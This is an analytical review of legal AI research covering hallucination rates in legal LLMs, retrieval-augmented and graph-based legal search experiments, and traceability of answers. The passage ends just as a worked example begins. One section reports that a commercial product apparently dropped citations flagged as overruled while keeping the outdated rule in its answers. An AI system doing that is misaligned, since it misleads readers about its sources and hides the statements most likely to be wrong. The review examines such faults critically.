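No database lists the correct statement of every holding, so for holdings they used a different method. They asked each model the same question twice, with a setting that lets its answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. A model that gives the same false answer twice passes this test, so the result is a minimum. GPT-4's rates on five of the questions were:

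| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is one case that it cites? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| Did it affirm or reverse the lower court? | 45% | 50% | – |
| What did it hold? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

The 0% in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the researchers gave the model each case's citation, which names the series of books that contains the opinion, and one series contains only Supreme Court opinions. GPT-4 did little better than chance on whether a court affirmed or reversed.

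Refusals can change these rates greatly. GPT-4 hallucinated 0.1% of the time when it was simply asked for a quotation from a court of appeals case, but 64% of the time when a few sample questions and answers came before the request. Most likely, GPT-4 usually declined the plain request, and the samples led it to produce a quotation whether or not it knew one.

The random sample also contains many cases that few lawyers look up. Three of the four models made errors much less often on the most influential tenth of Supreme Court cases, as measured by citations. A lawyer who asked only about famous cases would have seen fewer mistakes than the averages suggest. Dahl and colleagues did not test state courts. But the models made errors more often on lower federal court cases than on Supreme Court cases, so there is little reason to think they would have answered questions about New Mexico's appeal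 rulings any more accurately.

The models also accepted false assumptions. Dahl and colleagues asked the models what year the Supreme Court overruled cases that it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the premise 53% of the time and PaLM 2 every time. Llama 2 almost never did, but it often rejected true premises as well.

Dahl and colleagues expected that models connected to legal databases would soon solve the simpler of these questions, or at least hide the errors. Some companies were already promising this. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial products that retrieve documents before answering: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of guides written by lawyers. They compared these with GPT-4, which was given no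 documents.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that the results could not influence which questions they chose. Eighty were general research questions, including some about holdings. Seventy concerned law that varies between courts or has changed, 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers graded the responses by hand. Another grader, who had not seen those grades, agreed with 85% of them on a sample of 48 responses.

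Their definition of hallucination is broader than the earlier study's because it also covers citing a source that does not support the statement. An accurate response is both correct and properly cited. An incomplete response is a refusal to answer or an answer that gives no source for its main points.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and 18% incompletely, and hallucinated on 17%. For Westlaw, the figures were about 42%, 25% and 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about one question in six, but 62% of its answers were incomplete and only about a fifth were accurate. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three.

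That result supports retrieval, though less strongly than it first appears. Westlaw and Practical Law answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy. Westlaw's answers were also longer than those of the other two products, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error. The companies did not disclose exactly how their products worked, so differences other than retrieval may have affected the scores. The 17% for Lexis+ AI can't be compared directly with the 58% for GPT-4 in the earlier study, because both the questions and the definition changed.

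To find what caused the hallucinations, Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the product had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, which means that in many cases the product had found useful documents but the model had misread them.

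Identifying holdings was a particular problem. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California trial court refused to enforce a promise not to run a grocery store on a piece of land, and the appeal court reversed. Westlaw's product reported the trial court's refusal as the outcome. An appeal opinion has to describe the decision it reviews, so a model that has the whole opinion can still mistake the lower court's view for the holding. In another answer, the product treated a defendant's announcement about its own policy as a ruling by the court.

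The New Mexico system's answer about *KRM v. Caviness* has a smaller fault of this kind. It correctly gives the lack of irrigation as the court's reason, but then concludes that the rights "did not pass to Caviness" when he bought the land. The court had ruled out only an automatic transfer. On the scale from 0 to 3, one lawyer might give this answer a 3 and another a 2. (The answer about *Smith v. South* has more serious problems, which a later section examines.)

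### What a provision says

To measure what retrieval contributes, a researcher should keep the model and the questions the same and change only the text the model receives. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) did this with two sets of questions in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*. The first has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law in more than 50 American states and territories. The questions and answers come from an eviction-law database whose legally trained compilers looked up each answer in the statutes. The second has 3,010 multiple-choice questions from the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers.

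The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, and a version of Meta's Llama 3 that is smaller still. Each model answered the questions with no added text, with a passage that a search had found, and with the correct passage, which people had identified beforehand. In a fourth condition, GPT-3.5 wrote down from memory the legal rules that seemed to apply, and the model received that text in place of a real source. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the best search method shown for Llama:

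| Text added to the question | Housing, GPT-4o-mini | Housing, Llama 3 | Bar exam, GPT-4o-mini | Bar exam, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 58.8 | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| Rules recalled by GPT-3.5 | 68.5 | 70.2 | 47.9 | 42.7 |
| Retrieved passage | 71.7 | 70.3 | 50.2 | 45.0 |
| Correct passage | 78.0 | 75.3 | 62.8 | 57.4 |

On the housing questions, which are about the content of provisions, retrieval seems at first sight to help a lot. Giving GPT-4o-mini a retrieved statute raised its score by 23.5 percentage points, about four fifths of the improvement from giving it the correct statute. However, the researchers made the search easier by limiting it to the state in the question.

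In the second row, however, the rules that GPT-3.5 recalled raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 20.3 points, although they were not taken from any statute. They helped Llama as much as the best retrieved passage did. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the actual law. GPT-3.5 may have remembered general rules about eviction that the smaller models did not, and many states have similar rules.

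GPT-4o-mini's starting score also needs an explanation, since tossing a coin would give 50% on yes-or-no questions. The model may have leaned towards one answer or failed to commit to either, in which case almost any relevant text could have helped. This can't explain Llama's improvement, because Llama's answer was taken to be whichever of "yes" and "no" it gave the higher probability. If the study had compared only search with no search, the whole gain would have seemed to come from retrieval for both models. Even so, a reader can look up a retrieved statute, an advantage the table doesn't show.

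GPT-4o-mini got 22% of the housing questions wrong even when given the correct statute. Some of these may not be model errors, because Zheng and colleagues made many of the questions by splitting multiple-choice questions into separate parts, and a statute that answers the original question may not answer every part.

The New Mexico paper gives only an example of this kind of query, the question about sick leave. Besides the accrual rules, the system's answer covers what employees may use the leave for, how it carries over and what happens when an employer rehires someone. The answer follows the statute closely, but the paper includes no other answer to compare it with.

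### Where retrieval fails to help or does harm

The bar exam results are very different. The exam's questions ask how the law applies to an invented dispute, so they go beyond the three kinds of precise query. Retrieval gave GPT-4o-mini only 15 more correct answers out of 3,010, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving it the correct passage would have produced 392 more.

The main reason is that the search rarely found the right passage. With the method used for GPT-4o-mini, the first ten results included the correct passage for 14% of the bar exam questions and at least one correct statute for 69% of the housing questions. Housing questions use much the same terms as the statutes, while a bar exam question tells a story that may share hardly any words with the rule that decides it.

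In one bar exam question, a newspaper reports old rumours about who a woman's father was, and she sues for invasion of privacy. The newspaper's statements are true. The passage needed to answer the question states that truth is no defence to a claim for publishing private facts, but the rules GPT-3.5 wrote from memory suggested that it might be. A model that relied on those rules would have been worse off than one given no text. Errors like this may be why text written from memory lowered GPT-4o-mini's overall bar exam score by almost two points.

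Retrieving more text can also make answers worse. Zheng and colleagues ran Llama on ten retrieved passages, one at a time, and kept the answer with the highest model confidence. With the best search method, Llama's score on housing questions fell from 70.3% using only the top passage to 66.8% using all ten. Evidently, its confidence was sometimes highest when it was given the wrong statute.

No model in these tests had a lower average score with retrieved passages than with no text, but retrieval did harm individual answers. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, and its answer relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. The wording is similar, so a search based on similarity can easily confuse the two.

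Outdated law is a more serious danger because a collection can contain a great deal of it. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the "undue burden" test still applies to state restrictions on abortion, although the Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2022. One of the three articles the product cited has the phrase "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title, so the model had what it needed to give the right answer.

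Trying to filter out old law can hide errors instead of removing them. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the product added citations after writing the answer and suppressed those that Westlaw's citator had flagged. If so, the filter left the error in the answer, and readers had no citation to check for the statements most likely to be wrong.

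### Products tested in 2025

The studies discussed so far used models from 2024 or earlier. For its *VLAIR* report, published in October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, put 200 questions about United States law to a group of lawyers and four products. Three of the products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, are built for legal research, and the fourth was ChatGPT. Half of each score depended on accuracy, which required a correct answer with no incorrect elements.

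All four products beat the lawyers and finished within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). In a press release, Alexi reported 71% accuracy for the lawyers and 80% for itself, which means that about 40 of its 200 answers contained a mistake. With 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of five to six points, so a four-point gap is too small to rank the products.

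*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the products still had weaknesses on questions that involve several jurisdictions or ask for specific citations. To answer a question about several jurisdictions, a system must find the law of each one and keep the rules apart. A request for a specific citation is close to a precise query about a named authority, for which a good database ought to be most useful.

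None of the market leaders appears in the test's results, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part and then did not want its scores published. If companies can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results may look better than the market as a whole. The test also compares finished products, which differ in their models, instructions and sources, so it can't show how much worse ChatGPT or any of the others would perform without search. Newer models have also appeared since the test.

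Still, a general assistant scored within a few points of products built for lawyers. In its press release, Alexi emphasised that its product was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law, meaning statutes and court opinions.

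## What a graph adds to ordinary text search

To isolate what a graph contributes, a researcher would give the same model the same collection of law and change only the search method. Few studies come close. In most studies, the version with the graph also gets more text, an extra checking step or information that a real user would not have, and any of these could raise the score by itself.

### Topic groups in the New Mexico collection

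Barron and colleagues measured how often a search put the right document among its first ten results. They indexed each of their four collections in four ways: as whole documents, as chunks, as whole documents sorted by topic, and as chunks sorted by topic. These are the percentages of searches that succeeded:

| Collection | Whole documents | Chunks | Topics | Topics and chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
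| Constitution | 84.9 | 84.5 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| Statutes | 74.0 | 70.0 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| Court of Appeals | 29.3 | 43.7 | 75.5 | 80.7 |
| Supreme Court | 42.2 | 49.7 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

Whole opinions are hard to find because one vector has to represent everything in them. An opinion like *Smith v. South* covers a family quarrel, trial findings and a partial dissent, so its vector may not be especially close to that of a question about any one of these. Dividing the Court of Appeals opinions into chunks raised the success rate from 29.3% to 43.7%. Statutory sections are already short, and dividing them lowered the rate by four percentage points, probably because it separated rules from their conditions.

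Sorting by topic appears to help far more. With topics and chunks together, the rate for Court of Appeals cases reached 80.7%, and the right document also moved up the list. Each search scored 1 point if the right document came first, a half if second, a third if third, and so on. The average score for these cases rose from 0.19 to 0.59.

However, the researchers made the searches by topic easier by sending each question to the vector store for the topic it came from. A question about *KRM v. Caviness* would go straight to the store that contains *KRM*, and the program would never have to compare that case with most of the other 10,071. Someone with a real question does not know which store holds the answer.

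That help could account for much of the gain. The Court of Appeals tree ends in 420 groups, which hold 24 cases on average. If the researchers used these smallest groups, returning ten random cases from the right group would succeed up to 42% of the time (420 × 10 / 10,072). A real search of the whole collection, without chunks, succeeded less often than that. If they used the 27 broadest groups, random choice would succeed less than 3% of the time, and most of the gain would come from the search itself. Barron and colleagues do not say which level they used.

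A working system would have to choose the group itself. If it found nothing whenever it chose wrongly, it would need to choose correctly 54% of the time to match ordinary chunk search on Court of Appeals cases (43.7 / 80.7), and 79% of the time to match plain indexing of the statutes (74.0 / 94.2). The researchers could have measured how often a system chooses correctly by having a program pick the topic from the question alone.

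In the test, the program searched a smaller set of documents, which any database can do once someone has sorted them. It did not follow any edges between legal authorities, such as citations from one case to another or from a case to a statute.

### Parent sections and cross-references in German law

The German experiment directly tests the effect of following the graph's edges. Siddig and colleagues used the statement of facts from each of 12,037 decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, as a query. A vector search picked the five closest chunks from the 58 codes, and they checked how many of the provisions the court had cited were among them. They repeated the test with different chunk sizes, with and without following the graph's edges for one step.

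Longer chunks cover more provisions, so they would win a simple count. The researchers therefore adjusted for length:

score = (1,000 / *W*) × *R*

*R* is the share of the cited provisions that the search found, and *W* is the average number of words in one chunk. The score is hard to interpret because it is not a percentage, and because it uses the length of one chunk although the search returns five. Reversing the calculation gives the share. Subsection chunks average 70.6 words, and their score for finding the right subsection is 1.36:

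*R* = 1.36 × 70.6 / 1,000 ≈ 0.096

Five subsections therefore included about 9.6% of the subsections that the courts cited. The same calculation gives the other shares in this table:

| Text returned | Average words per result | Cited subsections found |
|---|---|---|
| Five 100-word chunks that ignore the law's structure | 100 | 8.5% |
| Five subsections | 71 | 9.6% |
| Five subsections, each with its whole section | 415 | 15.0% |
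| The same, plus the provisions that the subsections cite | – | 15.4% |

Splitting the codes at the legislature's own divisions works slightly better than cutting them every 100 words and uses less text. But a developer can do this without a graph by splitting the file at each subsection number.

Adding the whole section helps more. If a search finds the first subsection when the court cited the third, moving up to the parent section brings in the third too. But this makes each result almost six times as long, and accounting for the added words lowered the score from 1.36 to 0.36.

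Neither figure shows whether adding the parent sections is a good use of space. Five subsections with their parent sections total about 2,075 words, or fewer if any share a section. The same space would hold 29 separate subsections. If a plain search for the best 29 found more than 15% of the cited subsections, adding the parent sections would be a worse use of the space. Siddig and colleagues always started from five chunks and left other numbers for future work.

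Following cross-references added only 0.4 percentage points to the result with parent sections. One reason may be that the graph has no edges between codes, although courts regularly cite several codes together. The German test also gives no credit for retrieving text that no court cites, even if a lawyer needs it to understand another section. For example, a lawyer reading New Mexico's sick-leave section may need the federal definition it relies on.

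The score also favours short chunks. Single sentences scored highest for finding the right subsection, at 2.28, but if they average fewer than about 37 words, they find less of the law than the 100-word chunks do. A developer who pays for every word in the model's input may accept this, but a lawyer who needs the controlling provision would probably prefer to read more.

All these shares are low, partly because the task is difficult. A statement of facts may describe a leaking roof without using any of the statute's terms. Courts also cite rules on costs and procedure that nothing in the facts would suggest. If a decision cites ten subsections, a search that returns five can find at most half of them. The researchers did not have a model write answers, so the experiment cannot show how much better an answer would be with 15% of the cited law than with 9.6%.

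### Questions from clients in Iran

People rarely phrase a legal question the way a court states the facts of a case. *TUSI*, the set of test questions on Persian law, includes 1,999 questions from real consultations between lawyers and clients, each with the articles of law that support its answer. The set covers 7,261 articles, which the graph links to expert commentary and to the Supreme Court's unification rulings, binding decisions that settle disagreements between courts.

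The graph helped more here. In the best result, using it raised the share of relevant articles among the first five results by eight percentage points over the same kind of vector search without a graph. For questions that depend on a single article, a gain of that size would put the right article in the top five for eight more questions in every hundred.

The links to commentary and rulings may explain part of the difference from the German result. Clients describe their problems in everyday language, which *TUSI* stresses is far from the formal wording of an article. A commentary that discusses typical situations could connect the two, whereas a parent section is written in the same formal language as its subsections. But the German and Persian tests also differ in their questions, codes and scoring, so this is only a plausible explanation.

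### Graph alone, text alone and both

Better search should lead to better answers, but the two need separate tests. *Benchmarking KG-based RAG Systems* (Ongris, Darari and colleagues, 2025) compared complete answers to 251 questions about three European Union directives and three Indonesian regulations, on subjects such as product liability, wages and income tax. GPT-4o drafted questions and reference answers from the texts, and people corrected and added to them. GPT-4o also wrote the systems' answers and scored them from 0 to 1 against the reference answers.

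One of the programs tested, LlamaIndex, can search a graph, the text or both. Comparing these settings is the best-controlled test of what the graph adds, because the language model, embedding model and documents stay the same. Another program, LightRAG, also has several settings, including a narrow one that looks up particular items and their neighbours in the graph and a broad one that adds general themes.

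| Search | Average score | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex, graph only | 0.57 | 3.3 |
| LlamaIndex, text only | 0.82 | 1.8 |
| LlamaIndex, graph and text | 0.85 | 3.1 |
| LightRAG, graph only, narrow | 0.65 | 6.4 |
| LightRAG, graph only, broad and narrow | 0.76 | 7.4 |
| LightRAG, graph and text | 0.86 | 9.3 |

The graph-only searches did worst because their graphs stored only short statements about how items are related. LlamaIndex had a language model reduce the text to these statements, and anything they left out was lost. In the German graph, by contrast, every node holds its provision's full text.

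For example, an Indonesian income tax regulation sets a tax rate for each band of income, so a band needs a lower limit, an upper limit and a rate. The graph had nodes for the amounts and the rates, joined by edges labelled "up to", "above" and "subject to tax rate", but nothing tied a particular band to its rate. The system answered only one of several questions about the bands correctly, and it averaged 0.51 on the regulation. Adding the original text raised its average to 0.90.

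Adding a graph to the text brought a small benefit. LlamaIndex scored higher with both the graph and the text than with text alone on three of the six documents, lower on two and the same on one. Ongris and colleagues also counted answers that scored above 0.5 as good. By that measure, text alone did slightly better, with 86.5% good answers against 85.3%.

LightRAG's four-point lead over plain text search also depends on the averaging method. The published figures weight each document equally, although one has 87 questions and two have only 18. If every question counts equally, plain text search scores about 0.84 and LightRAG about 0.85.

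The test was also easy for plain search because the program searched only the document each question came from, and the longest of these has 86 articles. As in New Mexico, the researchers had already supplied the right part of the collection. With thousands of statutes to search, a graph might help more because it connects related provisions, or less because it leads to many irrelevant ones.

### Charge prediction and the cost of irrelevant law

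Irrelevant text can do a good deal of damage. Before testing their own system, Chen and colleagues gave a model the facts of Chinese criminal cases and the articles of law that applied. They then added articles that resembled the correct ones but did not apply. The model had to predict the charge, the applicable articles and the prison term:

| Articles supplied | Correct charge | Correct articles | Average error in prison term |
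|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct ones | 42.8% | 74.7% | 24.3 months |
| Correct ones plus two irrelevant | 34.9% | 57.2% | 27.7 months |
| Correct ones plus four irrelevant | 32.9% | 51.1% | 28.4 months |
| Correct ones plus six irrelevant | 29.8% | 46.8% | 31.7 months |

The correct articles were present every time, so adding text caused the whole decline. Graph search often collects extra text by following edges, so a search that finds one more relevant article and six irrelevant ones could easily make the answer worse. Even when given only the correct articles, the model named the wrong charge more often than the right one.

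For the main test, the researchers used two sets of cases, CAIL and CMDL, with about 570 cases in each. They chose a higher proportion of rare charges and of defendants facing several charges than courts normally see, which made the test harder. Each set has results for four kinds of crime. The following figures are simple averages of the eight accuracy scores, all using Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

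| Method | Average accuracy on charges |
|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 37.0% |
| Plain text search | 38.1% |
| LightRAG | 32.1% |
| G-Retriever | 35.9% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 42.3% |
| RAPTOR | 42.8% |
| LegalGraphRAG | 51.3% |

The preprint's overall averages do not match its individual scores. For one legal model, the reported average equals the lowest of its eight scores. The reported averages also put plain text search below the model without retrieval, at 33.3% against 35.2%, while simple averages of the individual scores put it slightly above. By both measures, plain search made little difference overall, and it lowered accuracy in three of the eight groups.

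Using a graph does not guarantee better results. Two general-purpose graph methods, LightRAG and G-Retriever, did worse than using no documents. RAPTOR, which did better, builds a tree of summaries instead of a network of legal relations.

LegalGraphRAG's lead is large, but the system combines several changes, including separating past cases from articles of law. In a preliminary test, Chen and colleagues used ordinary text search but gave cases and articles separate indexes, and retrieval of the correct articles improved by 25.3%. Separate indexes, which require no graph edges, keep descriptions of similar crimes from crowding out the more abstract wording of the law.

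Another change is the Auditor, which discards articles that do not fit the facts. Removing it lowered accuracy on CAIL from 40.9% to 37.5%, a difference of about 19 of the 568 cases. Removing the layered graph lowered accuracy to 33.7%. The graph therefore contributes more than the Auditor, but removing it also mixes cases and articles together again, which may explain some of the loss.

The evaluation does not test plain search with separate indexes and the same Auditor. The Auditor needs a checklist for each article, but a developer could attach that to an ordinary text file. Without this test, it is unclear how much of the 13-point lead over plain search comes from the graph's edges.

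The checking also makes the system slow. LegalGraphRAG took an average of 46 seconds and 10,664 tokens per case, compared with 11 seconds and 5,199 tokens for HippoRAG 2. However, LegalGraphRAG's graph took less time and fewer tokens to build than HippoRAG 2's. A court handling a few difficult cases might accept a 46-second wait, but that might be too long for a public website with thousands of users.

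### Vector and graph search on human-rights cases

*Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) compares vector search with graph search in an experiment. Models received a summary of the facts in each of 13 freedom of assembly cases before the European Court of Human Rights, and had to predict whether the court would find a violation and explain why. Both searches drew on the court's guide to its case law. The vector search returned passages from the guide, while the graph arranged the guide's content by the stages of the court's legal test, such as whether the state interfered with an assembly and whether the interference had a legitimate aim.

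The researchers also tried two combinations. In one, the model received the results of both searches side by side. In the other, GPT-5 first merged them into an outline of the questions to answer and the precedents to consider. There were seven set-ups, because the researchers ran GPT-5 with both low and high reasoning effort, and each faced every case three times. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

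| Model | No documents | Vector | Graph | Side by side | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 77 | 62 | 85 | 85 | 100 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 85 | 54 | 85 | 77 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 46 | 69 | 69 | 85 |
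| **Average** | **73** | **80** | **87** | **90** | **96** |

On average, the graph scored seven points higher than vector search, but it did better in only three set-ups, two of which used the same model. Vector search did better in three others, and Claude got every case right with both methods. With only 13 cases, each one is worth almost eight points.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o are the most informative because their training ended before the court decided these cases. The newer models may have been trained on the judgments. Both older models did better with vector search than with the graph, although for GPT-4o the difference was a single case.

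Vector search made GPT-5 less accurate. With high effort, the model got about eleven of the 13 cases right with no documents, seven with the retrieved passages, and eleven with the graph. The guide describes many earlier cases, and passages that resemble the facts may have led the model to the wrong comparison. If so, arranging the material by legal question may have prevented this.

Graph search could return up to 20,000 tokens, while vector search was limited to 12,000. In the graph version, a language model also removed irrelevant items and added summaries of earlier judgments from its own memory. Some of the advantage attributed to the graph may therefore come from the extra text, the filtering or the added summaries.

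In the merged version, GPT-5 prepared the outline for every model, including the two older ones that the researchers had chosen because their training data could not have included the judgments. GPT-5 was instructed not to predict the result, but its choice of decisive questions and precedents could still reflect a judgment it had learned in training. Even if it did not, GPT-4o had GPT-5's help. The researchers added the merged version after registering their study plan, so its top score is promising but unconfirmed.

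One of the weaker conditions in the study by Engel and colleagues is useful as a control because it gave the models a written explanation of the stages of the legal test but no search. Accuracy rose by only two points, which could be chance. The order of the questions was evidently not enough, and the models also needed the material that belonged under each one.

Language models also graded the written reasoning from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.68 with vector search and 0.71 with the graph. Putting both sets of results side by side did not improve on the graph alone, but the merged outline raised the grade to 0.78. The graders came from the same group of models that wrote the answers.

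### Other choices that change the score

The same graph method can do better than plain text search in one study and worse in another. HippoRAG 2 beat plain text search on Chinese criminal charges but scored lower on the European and Indonesian documents, at 0.78 against 0.82. LightRAG, when it searched graph and text together, did worse than plain text search on the Chinese charges and better on the European and Indonesian documents.

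Some of this comes from settings unrelated to graphs. Ongris and colleagues first ran HippoRAG 2 on the Indonesian tax regulation with an embedding model trained mainly on English, and it scored 0.69. With a multilingual one, it scored 0.94. On another regulation, telling the language model that the documents were in Indonesian raised the score from 0.69 to 0.78.

Asking LightRAG for one paragraph instead of several raised its score on a directive about digital content from 0.84 to 0.89. Longer answers had more room for unsupported statements. Changing the requested length improved LightRAG's score more than adding a graph to text search improved LlamaIndex's.

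The graph may also help less when the language model is stronger. On the CAIL cases, LegalGraphRAG's average lead over plain text search was 17 points with GPT-4o-mini, 10 with Qwen3-8B and 7.5 with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but today's best models are far more capable than any of these, so developers who use them may not see the same gains.

### Which legal questions benefit

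A graph should have its clearest advantage on questions that ask for a count or a list, but none of these experiments compared it with another search of the same collection on such questions. Barron and colleagues asked their system questions of this kind but compared its answers only with general language models' answers. Vector search returns a few similar passages, so it can't produce a complete count. A graph's citation edges can provide one, but so can an ordinary two-column table of opinions and the authorities they cite. A fair test would compare the graph with such a table.

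For questions about what a provision says, the best-supported use of structure is to fetch the text around a match. This helps most when a condition or definition is in another subsection, but wastes space when the matching subsection is complete on its own. The original wording has to stay available, as the tax bands show. If the user already knows which regulation applies and it is short, plain text search does nearly as well and answers faster.

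Text search can find a named case by its name or citation, so a graph adds little there. The graph's edges help with the next step, finding later decisions that changed the ruling. None of the experiments scored that step. The New Mexico test measured whether the right document appeared in the results, so a search that returned *KRM v. Caviness* but missed *Walker v. United States* would count as a success.

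Among the tests that scored answers, graph search improved most over plain search on questions that apply law to facts, such as predicting a criminal charge or a human-rights judgment. These questions are broader than precise legal queries and require a model to consider several rules in order. But in these tests, graph search also had extra text, filtering or checking that plain search did not. Repeating the tests with equal amounts of text, separate indexes for cases and statutes, and the same checking step for both searches would show how much of the gain remains.

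## What it means to trace an answer to a source

A graph that adds little accuracy could still be worth building if it let people check the answers. Barron and colleagues claim this benefit too, writing that their system lets the model cite specific paragraphs or clauses, "ensuring traceability and accuracy". But a citation can't ensure accuracy, and how much it contributes to traceability depends on what else the system records.

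### Definitions of traceability

Engineers use "traceability" to mean more than the recorded link between an answer and its sources and search steps. An international standard for software development, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), defines it as the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between items such as a requirement and a task. Two systems can therefore both be traceable even if one records far more than the other.

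*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) sets a higher standard, treating traceability as a way to put accountability into practice. It requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. For the New Mexico graph, that would include why the researchers chose Justia, how they had GPT-3.5 extract the citations, and whether anyone checked the results. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar requirement, the ability to reconstruct which files, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty by requiring automatic logging in high-risk systems.

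Settings are easy to misreport. The May 2025 version of the New Mexico paper gives the chunk size as 300 characters and the overlap as 500 words, which is impossible because the overlap would be longer than the chunk. The intended size was probably 3,000 characters. A settings file published with the results would have removed the doubt. Barron and colleagues' crawler logged the web addresses it visited, so there is a partial record of how the collection was built, but they describe no similar log of the searches behind each answer.

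### Citations, links, paths and logs

People use "trace" for at least four kinds of record. The simplest is a citation after a sentence. A language model can generate a citation token by token, as GPT-3.5 did with *Smith v. Jones*, so a citation alone does not show that the system retrieved anything. The reader has to look for the source and may find that it does not exist.

A link to a node is more reliable because a program can check that the node exists. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that turns legislation into rules and uses them to decide eligibility. Each passage given to the language model has a label, such as one for a paragraph of the British Nationality Act 1981, and the model cites these labels when it drafts a rule. A program then looks up each cited label and attaches the document, the section and a direct quotation.

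If the model leaves out a label or gives an invalid one, the program instead looks for a passage with a similar meaning. The reader may get a working link either way, but a link found by similarity is only a guess, made afterwards, about where the rule came from. A careful system would mark such links so that readers could tell them from links based on the model's own labels.

A path records how the search reached the source. *Auditable by Construction* (2026) gives an example from finance, in which two systems searched for the answer to a question about Amazon. A keyword search ranked a page from Nike's annual report first, with a score of 31.59, and the correct page from Amazon's report second, with 31.58, and passed both to the model. A reader can tell from the scores why Nike's page came first, but not why a question about Amazon should involve Nike. The graph search recorded a path from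 Amazon to its 2019 report and then to page 37, so a reader can see how the page relates to the question.

In law, a path could follow a "corrects" edge from *KRM v. Caviness* to *Walker v. United States*. But a path records only a successful search. If an answer about *KRM* has no path to a later case, the reader can't tell whether the program searched for later cases and found none or never searched.

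A replayable log lists every query in order, with the exact inputs and results, including searches that found nothing. It also identifies the versions of the graph and the software, so that another person can run the same queries and compare the results.

Even a complete log needs to be linked to the individual statements in the answer. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), which tests a system for checking claims in finance and other fields, argues that accountability requires tracing both the final claim and the steps that produced it. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, similarly argues that a system for law should let users trace each important claim to a particular provision, the version of that provision and the official act behind that version. The New Mexico answer on sick leave makes several statements, so a single link to section 50-17-3 would leave the reader to work out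 which subsection supports each one.

The published New Mexico answers are at the simple end of this range. The answer about unsigned bills cites article IV, section 22 of the state constitution. The answer about *KRM* gives no paragraph numbers, and the answer that counts 215 habeas corpus cases does not list them. The graph could supply paths and lists, but the paper includes no queries. A log for this system would also have to record whether each answer used the graph, because the system sometimes relies on vector search alone. For follow-up questions, the log would also need to include the earlier conversation, because the system takes it into account.

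### The five premises of auditability

Auditability requires more than any of these records, because an outsider must also be able to tell whether the answer is right. The argument that graph retrieval makes this possible has five premises:

1. The system records a link from the answer to a source.
2. The graph holds the right law.
3. The source supports the statement.
4. The answer depended on the source.
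5. Someone can check all this.

When a language model writes the answers, a developer can program the system to store the identifiers of the retrieved nodes with each answer. This recorded link is the only part of tracing that the system's design can guarantee.

Whether the graph holds the right law depends on the people and programs that filled it. If it contains *KRM* but not *Walker*, for example, nothing in it shows that the livestock remark is no longer good law. Whether a source supports a statement depends on what the source's text means. The *KRM* opinion would not support the statement that KRM owned the water, even if the system carefully recorded a link between them.

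It is harder to observe whether the answer depends on the source. A model may have learned in training that New Mexico employees earn an hour of sick leave for every thirty hours of work, and it might write that even if the retrieved section gave a different rate. A lawyer who cannot open the graph, or who would need a week to read the log, can't check any of this.

Evidence for one premise is therefore not evidence for the others, so each needs its own test. *From Traceability to Justifiability* makes a related point about software. Engineering standards already call for a trace that establishes why each part of a program exists, but the trace doesn't show whether the reason was good.

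### One dated question, step by step

De Martim's SAT-Graph API is the most detailed proposal for a replayable log of legal searches. A language model searches the graph of Brazilian legislation by calling functions from the API's fixed list, and the system can log each call with its inputs, results and time.

In one example, de Martim asks what the opening clause of Article 6 of the Brazilian constitution said on May 20, 2001. An amendment in 2000 added housing to the clause's list of social rights, and later amendments added food in 2010, transport in 2015 and a basic income in 2021. The versions share most of their words, so vector search has little basis for choosing the right one.

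The model first plans which functions to call. A full search would then go as follows:

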